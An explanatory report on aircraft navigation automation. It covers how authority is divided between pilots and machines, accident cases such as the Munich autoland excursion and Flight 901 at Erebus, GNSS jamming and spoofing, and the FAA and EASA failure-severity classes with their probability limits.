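# Catastrophic navigation failures in autonomous aircraft and the design of authority transfer

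## What aircraft navigation functions do and what it means to hand them over

An aircraft navigation function is a task that determines where the aircraft is, chooses its route, or produces the steering commands that keep it on that route. People once did all of this work. *Aerospace Human System Integration Evolution over the Last 40 Years* (Boy, 2020) traces how the flight crew on ocean crossings shrank from five to two. The radio operator left in the 1950s, the navigator in the 1970s, when inertial navigation systems arrived, and the flight engineer in the 1980s. Some of their tasks passed to the two remaining pilots and much of the rest to machines, which now hold an airliner on its route for hours and can land it in fog.

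Navigation can be handed over to machines in several quite different ways. A machine may supply a position and leave the steering to the pilot, steer along a path the pilot chose, or both choose the path and steer along it.

### Navigation, guidance and flight control

Engineers divide the job of getting a vehicle to its destination into navigation, guidance and control. *Introduction to Guidance, Navigation, and Control (GNC)* (Isser, 2022) defines navigation as establishing the vehicle's location, velocity and attitude, which is its orientation in space. Guidance works out the path to the destination and the changes of speed and direction needed to follow it. Control steers the vehicle and keeps it stable. In an aircraft, this means moving the elevators, ailerons and rudder, and pilots call it flight control. The term "navigation functions" covers navigation and guidance, but not control.

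In an airliner at 37,000 feet, 150 nautical miles from an airport under low cloud, navigation, guidance and flight control are separate tasks. The flight management system, the computer that stores the route and calculates how to fly it, handles navigation by continuously estimating the aircraft's position. It also handles guidance. When it calculates that the wind has carried the aircraft 200 metres left of the line between two waypoints, it commands a few degrees of bank to the right. The autopilot handles flight control by moving the ailerons until the wings reach that bank.

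Guidance begins the descent about 115 nautical miles from the runway, since a three-degree slope loses roughly 320 feet per nautical mile. Closer in, an air traffic controller assigns a heading that takes the aircraft across the beams of the instrument landing system (ILS), which come from two radio transmitters at the runway. The localizer marks the runway's centreline, and the glide slope marks the descent path. The pilots set the heading on the autopilot's control panel and arm its approach mode, and the autopilot starts following each beam when the aircraft reaches it.

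At this stage the aircraft no longer needs a latitude and longitude to stay on its path, because the receiver directly measures its deviation from each beam. The deviation is an angle, so guidance has to allow for distance. A tenth of a degree off the glide slope is 32 metres of height at ten nautical miles and less than two metres at half a mile. A correction suited to ten miles would throw the aircraft about at half a mile.

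At a typical 140 knots, the aircraft sinks at about 740 feet a minute. On the basic category of ILS approach, the pilots must climb away if they can't see the runway or its lights by 200 feet, about sixteen seconds from the ground. If the aircraft and airport have the right equipment, the autopilot can continue below that height in thicker fog. At around 50 feet it stops following the glide slope and raises the nose according to measured height above the ground, cutting the descent from twelve feet a second to two or three. After touchdown it steers along the localizer.

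Boy describes these tasks as nested loops, an idea he takes from Captain Etienne Tarnowski. The flight control loop works on a scale of about half a second and guidance on about 15 seconds. Navigation, by which Boy means following the programmed route, takes about a minute, and air traffic management, the outermost loop, takes about ten minutes. Each loop gets its target from the slower one around it, so the inner loops don't correct an error in an outer one. For example, if the position estimate is a mile out, guidance and flight control will hold the aircraft precisely on a line a mile from where it should be.

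Engineers automated the same loops from the innermost outward. Early autopilots regulated one quantity at a time, such as heading or speed. Automated guidance followed in the early 1980s, and integrated flight management in the mid-1980s. Boy argues that this last step changed the pilot's job from controlling the aircraft's path to managing the systems that control it.

### Where the information comes from

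Satellite positioning systems such as GPS fix a position to within metres. The receiver times signals from at least four satellites and solves for its three coordinates and the error in its own clock. An inertial unit needs no outside signal. Its gyroscopes and accelerometers measure rotation and acceleration, and a computer adds these up from a known starting point to estimate its position. Small measurement errors also add up, so the estimate drifts by roughly a nautical mile an hour in airline equipment.

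Ground-based radio aids, such as the ILS, are older. IEEE's *Aircraft navigation* explains that, between airports, VOR stations give lateral guidance and distance measuring equipment gives range. This range is the straight-line distance to the station, so when an aircraft is directly overhead at 36,000 feet, the equipment reads six nautical miles. *Chapter 1. Air Navigation* of the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) manual for pilots warns that cockpit displays can briefly give false indications when a ground transmitter's main signal generator is out of action.

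Height comes from two instruments that measure different things. Air data computers turn pressure readings from probes on the fuselage into airspeed and altitude, with no reference to the ground. The radio altimeter bounces a signal off whatever lies directly below, so it works well for the last 50 feet but is poor at detecting a cliff ahead. According to SKYbrary's *Terrain Avoidance and Warning System (TAWS)* page, the original form of terrain warning relied only on the radio altimeter and how fast the ground was closing. Stored terrain maps let the equipment detect terrain ahead, and the UK regulator, the CAA, notes that they allow a warning of rising ground well before the radio altimeter would trigger one. These maps, like the route databases that hold waypoints and runways, are only as useful as the aircraft position the computer looks up in them.

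Cameras are a more recent addition. Isser describes software that tracks features from one image to the next and uses their motion to correct an inertial unit when satellite signals are missing.

Computers blend these sources, commonly with a method called a Kalman filter. The filter first predicts the aircraft's state from its last estimate and attaches a figure for how uncertain that prediction is. When a measurement arrives, the filter averages the two and gives more weight to the more certain one. For a single coordinate:

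new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction), with K = σp² / (σp² + σm²)

Here σp and σm are the standard deviations, or typical errors, of the prediction and the measurement. Suppose the inertial prediction has a typical error of 300 metres and a satellite fix has one of 100 metres. K is then 0.9, so the estimate moves nine tenths of the way to the fix, and its typical error falls to 95 metres, slightly better than the fix alone. This assumes that the error figures are right. A fix that is a mile out but is still assigned a typical error of 100 metres also moves the estimate nine tenths of the way towards it, unless a separate check rejects it.

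### Automation, autonomy and authority

Billings (1991) wrote *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* for NASA when two-pilot, highly automated airliners had been flying for about a decade. Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, credits Billings with the now widely accepted definition of automation as "a process that controls a function or task without human intervention". Autonomy is harder to define, but unlike automation, it concerns who makes the choices rather than who does the work.

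*Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026), a paper on computer systems, borrows the well-known scheme that carmakers use to grade automation. It points out that the scheme ranks a vehicle by which decisions the machine makes, within what limits, and who is responsible for a failure, not by how intelligent the machine is. A level 4 car drives itself only within conditions that people have set, such as an area, a kind of weather and a class of road, and within them it must be able to reach a safe state with no human available. The passenger still picks the destination. By the same reasoning, an autopilot following an ILS beam is highly automated but hardly autonomous, because it makes no important decisions. A system that picked the diversion airport after an engine failure would be autonomous in that function even if its calculations were trivial.

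When a machine makes choices, it matters who has allowed it to. Authority is the power, given by design or rule, to decide or act in a function without another party's consent. Responsibility means being answerable for the outcome, whoever performed the function. Ability means having the information, time, and skill or computing power to perform the function, and some way to move the controls.

Ability, authority and responsibility can rest with three different parties in one cockpit. For example, a first officer may be flying a descent by hand in cloud, with the captain monitoring and a ridge ahead. Only the terrain warning computer can detect the ridge, but it has no authority to act. Billings observed that warning devices of this sort alert the pilots and leave the avoiding manoeuvre to them, and terrain warnings in airliners still generally work that way. The first officer, as the pilot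 flying, has the authority to pull up without asking anyone. The captain is responsible for the flight, despite not having touched the controls.

This arrangement is workable because the alarm gives the first officer the missing information and the captain can take the controls at any moment by saying so. A common design rule is that no party should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. A design breaks this rule if it makes a pilot answer for a flight path the pilot cannot change, or if it lets a computer steer by a position it cannot check.

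The captain's right to take over is the authority to change who is in control. Designers can leave that right open for use in flight or decide who is in control before the aircraft leaves the factory. Morris and Young, in *On the Transition and Migration of Flight Functions in the Airspace System*, distinguish autopilot modes, where the pilot delegates a task and can take it back, from authority that automation holds by design, regardless of what the pilot delegates. Envelope protection is an existing example of authority held by design. On the fly-by-wire aircraft that Billings describes, it prevents pilots from flying outside limits set by the designers. Morris and Young expect this kind of authority to grow, and designers to bear a larger share of operational risk as it does.

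Fixing an allocation in advance makes it predictable, but *What to Automate* (2013) attributes many of automation's unexpected losses of efficiency and safety to designers who set its type and level permanently. Exchanging authority in flight avoids that rigidity but requires deciding who may start the exchange. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* describes giving this power to the human, the computer, or both, in which case each suggests changes for the other to approve.

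A group of people can also lose its authority entirely. Air traffic controllers used to order pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft came too close. The Traffic-alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) now detects nearby aircraft and issues those orders. Boy writes that this moved authority from the ground to the aircraft and from humans to machines. In the usual installation, however, the pilot still flies the manoeuvre, so the machine has taken over only part of the function.

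### Four stages and ten steps

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provided the standard way to describe such partial handovers. It divides a function into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action, and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. TCAS collects signals from other aircraft, calculates which of them will pass too close, and selects a climb or a descent, which leaves only the last stage to the pilot. With an autopilot-flown ILS approach, the pilots decide to make the approach and the autopilot carries it out.

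The degree of automation can also vary within a single stage. Lecture slides from NASA illustrate this with a collision-avoidance aid. At the assessment stage, the aid may display all nearby traffic or only the aircraft most likely to be a threat. At the decision stage, it may offer a choice between climbing and turning left, or it may order a climb.

Most writers measure the degree of automation at the decision stage on a ten-step scale. MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up the first version in 1978 for remotely operated undersea vehicles. The steps below follow the version by Parasuraman and colleagues, as Gawron reproduces it.

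| Step | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the human decides and does everything |
| 2 | Lays out all the options |
| 3 | Cuts the options down to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation once the human approves |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, and always reports afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only on request |
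| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to report |
| 10 | Decides and acts with no regard to the human |

Suppose a line of thunderstorms lies across the route. At step 3, the flight management system shows two or three routes around it, and the pilots pick one and enter it. At step 6, the system selects a route, displays it, and turns the aircraft after thirty seconds unless a pilot cancels. At step 10, it turns the aircraft without notifying the pilots or letting them refuse. The weather radar and the route calculation could be identical in all three designs.

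Sheridan, who originated the ten-level scale, remarked in 2000 that its published level descriptions had been "taken more seriously" than he had expected. The STS Roundtable, a network concerned with the joint design of technology and organisations, quotes his remark with approval and objects that a single line from low to high can represent only those cases in which more automation means less human control. Gawron reports that some aircraft operators recognise just three levels instead of ten: hand flying, autopilot with the crew directing it for short periods, and autopilot coupled to the flight management computer for hours at a time. NASA and EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, have their own scales.

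Sheridan's steps also leave out whether the pilot can stop the automation once it is acting. An autopilot on an ILS approach acts and displays what it is doing, which puts it at about step 7, and it would still be there if the pilot had no way to disconnect it. A step number therefore does not replace asking who decides, who acts, and who can stop each navigation function. For the automatic landing in fog, the pilots decide to attempt it, the autopilot flies it, and either pilot can break it off. For the TCAS order, the computer decides, the pilot acts, and the pilot can in effect stop it by doing nothing. How much each answer matters depends on what happens when the function fails, and for some navigation functions the result can be what regulators class as catastrophic.

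## Why a navigation failure in flight can be catastrophic

A working navigation function saves some fuel and a few minutes on each flight, and it frees the pilots to attend to other things. These benefits are small, but one wrong output close to the ground can destroy the aircraft and kill everyone aboard. It takes the benefits of a very large number of good flights to offset that loss.

Suppose, for illustration, that an automated function saves $100 a flight and a crash costs $1 billion, including a value for the lives lost. The savings exceed the losses only if the function causes fewer than one crash in ten million flights. For comparison, IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents of every cause and severity in 38.7 million flights during 2025, or about thirteen in ten million. Anyone who refuses to put a price on the lives will want an even lower crash rate.

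The gap between the benefit of getting navigation right and the possible harm of getting it wrong is wider in flight than in most other settings, partly because of how aircraft move and partly because of how their systems share information.

### An aeroplane cannot stop and wait

An aeroplane that loses track of its position cannot stop, as a train or a self-driving car can, because its wings hold it up only while it keeps moving. On an approach at 140 knots, it covers 72 metres every second while the crew works out what is wrong. It can circle, but only over ground that the crew knows to be low enough, and only while the fuel lasts.

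The closest a crew can come to stopping is to break off the approach and climb away, which pilots call a go-around. Crews practise it, and it usually works. But the aircraft must still be in the air, and it must be roughly where the crew thinks it is, because procedure designers check one particular path for obstacles.

Motion turns a small error of direction into a large error of position:

sideways speed = ground speed × sin(track error)

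An aircraft flying at 120 knots, or about 62 metres a second, on a track three degrees off course drifts sideways at about 3.2 metres a second (the sine of three degrees is 0.052). At that rate, it would use up a 40-metre margin in about 12 seconds. A pilot who needs five seconds to notice the drift and take hold of the controls loses 16 of those metres before starting to correct, and more while turning back.

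In cruise, the same three-degree error is a much smaller problem. An airliner at 450 knots drifts off course faster, at 12 metres a second, but a nautical mile of clear air to the side gives the crew two and a half minutes to correct it. Controllers keep aircraft en route miles apart or at least 1,000 feet apart in height, and the ground is usually far below. On final approach, the aircraft is descending towards the ground, and other aircraft are heading for the same runway or just leaving it. Designers cannot widen the margin there because landing requires getting close to the ground, so navigation has to be most precise when there is least time to correct it.

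### An automatic landing at Munich

On 3 November 2011 a Singapore Airlines Boeing 777 came in to land at Munich with 162 people aboard. The cloud base was 300 feet and the visibility two kilometres. The captain chose to let the autopilot land the aircraft, as the airline's manual recommended in such weather. The BFU, Germany's air accident investigator, reconstructed the landing from the flight recorders and ground radar.

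The localizer's transmitter stands beyond the far end of the runway, and a large object in front of it can bend the beam. In thick fog, controllers hold back departing aircraft to keep the beam undisturbed for landing aircraft. That day the fog had lifted enough for controllers to return to normal spacing, and the 777's crew did not tell them that the landing would be automatic. The controllers let a smaller jet take off ahead of the 777. It started from partway along the runway and climbed slowly, so it was still low and in front of the transmitter when the 777 crossed the threshold.

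Below about 110 feet, the 777 was receiving a distorted localizer beam. It had three localizer receivers, so that a faulty one could be detected when its reading differed from the other two. All three picked up the same bent beam, so no warning appeared. The 777 also had a monitor designed to detect a disturbed beam and make the autopilot ignore it, but the autopilot still followed the beam. The ground monitors that check the localizer's signal didn't register the disturbance because it was too brief.

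The crew noticed at about 30 feet, when the aircraft banked slightly to the left. BFU's analysis of the cockpit sounds suggests that the captain pressed the go-around buttons just as the left wheels touched the runway. The 777's logic disables the automatic go-around once the aircraft is on the ground, so nothing happened. The autopilot was still engaged and kept steering along the localizer, and the captain's first pushes on the rudder pedals had no effect. About seven seconds after touchdown, the aircraft ran off the left side of the runway at 123 knots. By then, both pilots were pushing the pedals hard enough to disconnect the autopilot. The aircraft swung right, crossed the runway and stopped in the grass on the other side, 42 seconds after crossing the threshold.

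These figures fit the drift formula. The runway is 60 metres wide, so its edge is 30 metres from the centreline, and the 777 reached the edge after rolling a little over 500 metres. That is an average error of about three degrees, or less if the aircraft touched down left of centre. It strayed at most about 40 metres from the centreline.

The 777 left the runway beside taxiway B4. The event injured nobody and damaged only some crops, and BFU classed it as a serious incident. Dry weather and a firm runway shoulder kept the wheels from sinking in. Less than 90 seconds before touchdown, ground radar had shown aircraft waiting to depart at B1, B2 and B3. Judging this failure by its outcome would understate its severity, because softer ground or a slightly different path could have made it fatal.

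### Guidance that is wrong and looks right

The Munich crew had no warning because the equipment detected no fault. Engineers call this misleading guidance, meaning guidance that is wrong but looks right, with no alert in time. They distinguish it from loss of function, in which the system stops giving guidance and alerts the crew. Loss of function at least lets the crew know there is a problem, whereas a crew with misleading guidance keeps acting on it. The more reliable the system has been, the less reason the crew has to check other sources.

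Air New Zealand Flight 901 is an extreme case. On 28 November 1979, a DC-10 took 257 people from Auckland on a sightseeing trip over Antarctica. It flew straight and level at 260 knots into the lower slopes of Mount Erebus, a 12,450-foot volcano, killing everyone on board. According to the *Report of the Royal Commission to Inquire into the Crash* (1981), the aircraft was exactly on its programmed track.

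The DC-10 used an inertial system to fly itself from one stored waypoint to the next. Nineteen days before the flight, the captain and first officer had attended a briefing where they saw a flight plan whose last leg ran down the middle of McMurdo Sound, a flat expanse of sea ice about 40 miles wide. The commission concluded that the captain plotted this track on his own maps the night before departure. At about 1.40 the next morning, airline staff changed two digits of the final waypoint's longitude in the computer that printed the flight plans. Nobody told the crew, who typed the new figures into the aircraft's computer believing they were the old ones.

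The change moved the waypoint 27 miles to the east. This turned the 337-mile last leg by less than five degrees, but it moved the far end of the track from open ice to the mountain. The crew checked the navigation system at two points on the way south, the Balleny Islands and Cape Hallett, and found it as accurate as ever. These checks could not have exposed the problem, because they compared the aircraft's position with its route, and only the part of the route beyond Cape Hallett had changed.

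About forty miles from McMurdo, the captain disconnected the aircraft from its programmed track and circled down through a gap in the cloud from 17,000 feet to 3,000. He then reconnected it, which the commission took as strong evidence that he was sure the track led down the Sound. The air below the cloud was clear, but an unbroken overcast above unbroken snow had produced a whiteout, an illusion in which rising snow looks level. None of the five people on the flight deck saw the mountain. The flat ice ahead ran for only about six miles before the slope began, less than a minute and a half away at the aircraft's speed.

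The commission listed ten contributing factors and concluded that the crash would not have happened if any one of them had been absent. Its head, Judge Peter Mahon, called the airline's unannounced change to the route the dominant cause. According to Te Ara's *The Erebus disaster*, the official accident report instead found that the pilots had been flying too low in whiteout conditions, and the Court of Appeal later decided that Mahon had exceeded his terms of reference. The regulator had set a minimum altitude of 16,000 feet for the approach to Ross Island, where Erebus stands. Mahon found that the airline had long ignored that limit and had authorised its captains to fly lower.

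The two inquiries disagreed about who should have prevented the crash, but they agreed that the guidance had followed the stored route accurately into the mountain. In 1979, no equipment aboard could compare that route with the height of the ground along it.

### One position feeds many systems

Modern terrain warning systems can make that comparison, and one would probably have alerted the Erebus crew in time. But the warning relies on the same calculated position as the map display and the guidance, and that position now usually comes from satellites. If the position is wrong, all three can be wrong. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one event causes several supposedly independent channels to fail.

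Interference with satellite signals has made navigation failure a routine concern. Jamming blocks the signals, while spoofing substitutes false ones, from which the receiver calculates a false position. CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference Jamming and Spoofing* (2026), from the trade body for air traffic control providers, notes that aircraft systems generally detect the effects of jamming and often alert the crew. Jamming therefore mostly causes a loss of function, whereas spoofing can produce misleading guidance. EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a safety bulletin issued in July, rates spoofing as the greater risk because crews may take longer to notice it. No alert identifies the type of interference, and each type can cause effects that look like the other's.

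IATA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) links the affected systems to the accidents they could lead to. The main ones are these:

| System | Possible effect of interference | Possible accident |
|---|---|---|
| Position calculation | Degraded or false position | Collision with terrain |
| Terrain warning | False "pull up" order, or no order when one is due | Collision with terrain |
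| Position broadcasts to controllers and other aircraft | Missing or false position | Mid-air collision |
| Text messages between controllers and pilots | Loss of the link | Mid-air collision |
| Runway overrun protection | Loss of the function | Running off the runway |

False terrain warnings deserve the most attention. EASA describes false "pull up" orders in cruise, descent, approach and landing. Pilots train to obey that order at once, and in some cases they climbed steeply without coordinating with air traffic control. The aircraft also gives "pull up" orders priority over traffic alerts, so a crew responding to a false one could miss a warning about a real aircraft. ICAO (2026), the United Nations aviation agency, lists switched-off terrain warning systems among the effects of interference, and these leave the crew without protection from real high ground. The list also includes aircraft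 on which the crew cannot disconnect the GPS input from the systems that use it.

A false position reading can also outlast the interference that caused it. IATA looked at about 370,000 flights and found that receivers often took more than 30 minutes to recover. An aircraft can therefore pass through interference in cruise, where there is room for error, and still have a false reading when it begins its approach.

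Loss of GPS signal in flight is now common. IATA's flight data programme, to which more than 300 operators contribute, recorded 28.1 losses per 1,000 flights in 2021 and 56.1 in 2024. The provisional figure for 2025 is 57.1, so the rate may be levelling off, although late reports could still raise that figure. The data come from equipment on the aircraft, so they do not depend on pilots choosing to file a report.

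Spoofing appears to be growing faster than jamming. Creamer Media's *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation* (2026) reports that jamming incidents rose by 67% and spoofing incidents by 193% between 2023 and 2025, based on IATA's separate collection of incident reports. Some of that rise may be due to crews getting better at recognising and reporting incidents. RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), which relays an *Aviation Week* article, cites EASA's count of about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach. It also repeats an estimate that the true number is 50 times higher, but doesn't explain where the estimate comes from.

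Most of the interference occurs near conflict zones. In the week to 25 November 2026, Ankara's airspace topped EASA's list of affected regions, followed by the Emirates'. The United States has far fewer cases. *Military GPS Jamming Under Scrutiny In Fatal New Mexico Medevac Accident* (Walsh, 2026) cites a pilots' association's figures of four disruption events over the continental US in 2020, 50 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. But GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), an audit for the US Congress, found that the FAA had not finished assessing these risks and could not detect every kind of radio interference in real time.

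### When the pilots are the fallback

A crew that knows it has lost satellite guidance can navigate by radio aids, headings from a controller, or the view from the window. The crew of a Beech C90 air ambulance used some of these on the night of 14 May 2026, but the aircraft hit a mountain near Ruidoso, New Mexico, killing both pilots and two flight nurses. The *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) from the NTSB, the US accident investigator, gives a timeline but assigns no cause. The final report is due in 2027.

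The aircraft left Roswell at about 23:52 to collect a patient. Notices in the crew's pre-flight briefing warned that military jamming might make GPS unavailable across the area that night, and that the automated weather broadcast at the destination was out of service. Eight minutes into the flight, a controller told the crew that the aircraft was 1,000 feet above its assigned altitude. The pilot replied that they were correcting it, had lost GPS and needed a heading. The crew first asked for the satellite-based approach to the airport, but soon switched to the ILS because of the GPS problem. Three other aircraft on the same frequency also reported losing GPS.

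The controller gave the crew headings towards the ILS and asked a supervisor to have the military stop the jamming. By 00:07:34 the aircraft's position broadcasts, which had slowed to one a minute, were back to normal. Less than a minute later, about 31 miles from the airport, the crew reported Ruidoso in sight and offered to continue visually. The controller cleared them for a visual approach, on which the pilots are responsible for avoiding terrain. At about 00:10 the supervisor told the military it could resume jamming, and the broadcasts slowed again.

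The Capitan Mountains, which rise to 10,201 feet, lay between the aircraft and the airport. The sky was clear and there was no moon. The aircraft turned towards the airport, descended, then climbed again for about the last 40 seconds. It hit the mountain at about 00:15, at an elevation of about 9,950 feet, 230 feet below a radio station on the summit.

The evidence so far doesn't support blaming the jamming. John Cox, a retired airline pilot, told the Associated Press that losing GPS should not cause a crash and that there must be more to the accident (ABC News, *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed*, 2026). He also asked why a crew that could see the runway would fly into a mountain. On a moonless night, a crew can see a town's lights beyond a ridge without seeing the ridge itself, though investigators have not said that this happened. The preliminary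 report also doesn't establish whether the crew had GPS in the last five minutes, or was using it.

The ILS may not have been a sound alternative either. The charts for both of the airport's instrument approaches prohibit flying them without a local altimeter setting, the air pressure figure that makes the altimeter read correctly. The weather broadcast that normally supplies this figure was out of service. The crew may have gotten it from another source, but the report does not mention one.

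The accident is relevant to design even without a known cause. The navigation system lost function rather than giving misleading guidance, a notice had warned the crew to expect the failure, they recognised it within minutes, and a controller was helping them. Pilots can also fail, so a designer who relies on them to take over after a navigation failure needs to estimate how well they will perform at night, near high ground, with several extra tasks to handle at once.

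### Most navigation failures are harmless

Two crashes and a runway excursion arguably give a distorted picture. Between August 2021 and December 2025, IATA's programme recorded about 1.5 million losses of GPS signal. Airlines averaged 44 accidents a year from all causes over the five years to 2025, according to IATA's annual safety report. Even if GPS loss had caused all of these accidents, which it did not, fewer than one loss in 6,000 would have ended in an accident. EASA does not currently consider the interference an "unsafe condition", the finding that would let it order mandatory action. A separate EASA post, *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing* (2026), states that aviation is not becoming unsafe and that an affected aircraft remains fully controllable.

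The objection is correct about the average, but the average combines situations with very different margins for error. If an aircraft loses GPS for five minutes and relies on an inertial unit that drifts by one nautical mile an hour, its position estimate will end up about 150 metres off. Nobody would notice that error in cruise, but on a final approach in cloud it matters, because it is two and a half times the width of the Munich runway.

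In the accidents, too, the severity of the failure depended on the circumstances. If the beam had bent for the same short time when the 777 was ten miles from Munich, the autopilot would have had minutes to return to the centreline. Flight 901 would have passed safely over Erebus with the same wrong waypoint if it had been flying at 16,000 feet. No single severity rating for "loss of GPS" or "wrong waypoint" could be right throughout a flight, so the rating has to specify the phase in which the failure happens.

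## Rating the severity of each failure, phase by phase

The same navigation failure can be harmless in cruise and fatal on final approach, so aircraft designers rate its severity separately for each phase of flight. They do this in a functional hazard assessment early in a project, because the ratings determine how reliable the equipment has to be and how much backup it needs.

For airliners, the main US guidance is the FAA's advisory circular AC 25.1309-1B, *System Design and Analysis* (2024). It describes one accepted way to comply with the regulation on equipment failures, and manufacturers may propose another.

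### How designers rate a failure

In outline, the assessment runs as follows:

1. Name the function by what it does for the aircraft, such as "guide the aircraft down the approach path". The choice of equipment can wait.
2. List the ways the function can fail. It can stop, give wrong output that looks right, respond too late, or operate when nobody wants it to.
3. Take each phase of flight in turn and assume bad conditions. If the aircraft's design allows it to land in thick fog, the FAA normally expects designers to treat the fog as certain, so they get no credit for its rarity.
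4. Describe the effects on the aircraft, the crew and the other occupants, along with anything that would worsen or soften them. Smoke in the cockpit or a long flight to the nearest airport worsens them. A second, unaffected system that does the same job softens them.
5. Assign the severity class that fits the worst effect.
6. Record the assumptions, especially those about what the crew will notice and do.

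Rating functions one at a time can miss the worst cases. The FAA warns that failures that are minor or major separately can be catastrophic in combination. A designer might rate the loss of the map display as minor and the loss of terrain warning as major. If both rely on the same satellite receiver, losing them together over high ground at night needs its own rating.

### Severity classes and their probabilities

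The FAA uses five classes and pairs each with the highest probability it will accept. The figures are averages per flight hour.

| Class | Aircraft | Crew | Other occupants | Highest acceptable probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | No effect | No extra work | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Safety margins slightly smaller | Slightly more work | Discomfort | "Probable": 1 in 1,000 |
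| Major | Margins significantly smaller | Significantly more work, or discomfort | Distress, perhaps injuries | "Remote": 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Margins much smaller | Too overloaded or distressed to rely on | A few serious or fatal injuries | "Extremely remote": 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Usually destroyed | Death or incapacitation | Two or more deaths | "Extremely improbable": 1 in a billion |

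EASA's counterpart, AMC 25.1309, has the same classes and probabilities. The FAA's previous circular, from 1988, had no separate hazardous class, and the agency added one only with its rule *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which took effect that September. According to that rule, EASA had adopted the matching criteria in January 2020. Most of the remaining differences are in wording or structure.

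An extremely improbable failure is one that nobody expects to happen during the combined working lives of all aircraft of a type. For example, 5,000 airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years will accumulate 375 million hours. A failure with a probability of one in a billion per hour has about a 31% chance of happening at least once in that time. The one-in-a-billion limit is approximate because data on component failures are imprecise, and the FAA may accept a calculated probability up to three times as high.

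The one-in-a-billion figure comes from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They wanted system failures on Concorde to cause fewer than one severe accident in ten million hours. Checking this by adding up every possible failure was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred potentially catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of the limit, which came to one in a billion flight hours.

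The figure of a hundred failures was only an assumption. If an aircraft had a thousand such failures, all exactly at the limit, they would together cause one accident in a million hours, ten times the intended rate. The FAA has kept the one-in-a-billion limit because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable safety record. It also stresses that the limit is not a target for the accident rate, and that a calculation that meets it is not enough if experience shows that the failure can occur.

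Averaging over a whole flight could hide a dangerous landing fault. Suppose a fault matters only during landing and has a probability of five in a billion per landing. Averaged over a ten-hour flight, this is 0.5 in a billion per hour, which is within the limit. The FAA doesn't allow this averaging for a failure that matters in only one phase. It treats each flight as lasting one hour, so the fault counts as five in a billion per hour and the design fails.

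### No single failure may be catastrophic

For airliners, the Code of Federal Regulations also requires that no single failure, however unlikely, result in a catastrophic failure condition. A part that breaks once in 100 billion hours easily meets the numerical limit, but the design is still unacceptable if that failure alone would destroy the aircraft. Designers have to assume that any one element can fail on any flight and show that the aircraft would survive.

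The FAA makes an exception for failures that any experienced engineer would agree will not happen, but it does not let manufacturers use probability calculations to make that case. It also counts any group of failures as one unless the designer can show that they are independent. A single failure can stop three navigation computers if they share a power supply, or make all three wrong if they take their position from the same sensor.

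It is less clear how deliberate interference fits in. The FAA expects an assessment to consider external events, including the condition of navigation services, but its definition of an external event excludes sabotage and similar intentional acts. A manufacturer could read this as excluding spoofing. It is safer for a designer to treat the satellite signal as one element that can fail for any reason, and to ask what the aircraft would do next.

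Two independent elements are not enough if one can fail unnoticed. A monitor, which checks a function's output against other evidence, can stop working years before anyone needs it. The 2024 rule mostly addresses these hidden failures. If a hidden failure and one more failure would together be catastrophic, the manufacturer must first try to design the combination out. Where that is impractical, the chance that the hidden failure is already present must be no more than one in 1,000, and the second failure must happen no more than about once in 100,000 hours. The combination must still meet the one-in-a-billion limit. For example, if there is a one-in-1,000 chance that a monitor has failed, the computer it checks may produce a dangerous wrong output at most once in a million hours.

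### Smaller aircraft have looser limits

The US regulation for small aeroplanes, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Equipment, systems, and installations*, pairs severity and probability in the same words, so a catastrophic failure must again be extremely improbable. It contains no explicit ban on single failures. The numbers behind the words also differ. In AC 23.1309-1E, its circular for small aeroplanes, the FAA sets these limits for catastrophic failures:

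| Aeroplane | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|
| One piston engine, up to 6,000 lb | 1 in a million |
| Several engines or a turbine, up to 6,000 lb | 1 in 10 million |
| Over 6,000 lb | 1 in 100 million |
| Commuter category | 1 in a billion |

The FAA derived the first figure the same way as the Concorde one. Light single-engine aircraft had about one fatal accident per 10,000 hours of flying in poor visibility. The agency attributed a tenth of these accidents to aircraft systems and divided that share among ten potentially catastrophic failures instead of a hundred, because the aircraft are simpler. A looser limit also makes it cheaper to fit equipment such as an autopilot or a terrain display, which may prevent more accidents than its own faults cause.

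This argument is weaker when a small aircraft does what an airliner does. EASA lists the airliner rule on equipment failures among the relevant requirements for small aeroplanes that fly approaches with a decision height of 100 feet. A designer who moves a navigation function from a light aircraft to an airliner, or uses it for a more dangerous task on the same aircraft, cannot assume the old rating still applies.

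### Why misleading guidance must be rarer than lost guidance

ICAO's *Annex 10*, which contains the international standards for landing aids, quantifies the risks of false guidance and lost guidance separately. It defines the integrity of an instrument landing system as the trust that a user can place in its information, and expresses it as the probability of not radiating false guidance. Continuity is the probability of not losing the signal.

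The standards group these requirements into levels. The Civil Aviation Authority of the Philippines (2023), whose regulations follow Annex 10, requires at least Level 3 for the localizer and glide slope on Category II and III approaches, which continue below 200 feet. Level 3 sets these limits for each transmitter:

| Failure | Highest acceptable probability |
|---|---|
| False guidance (integrity) | 0.5 in a billion in any one landing |
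| Lost signal (continuity) | 2 in a million in any 15 seconds |

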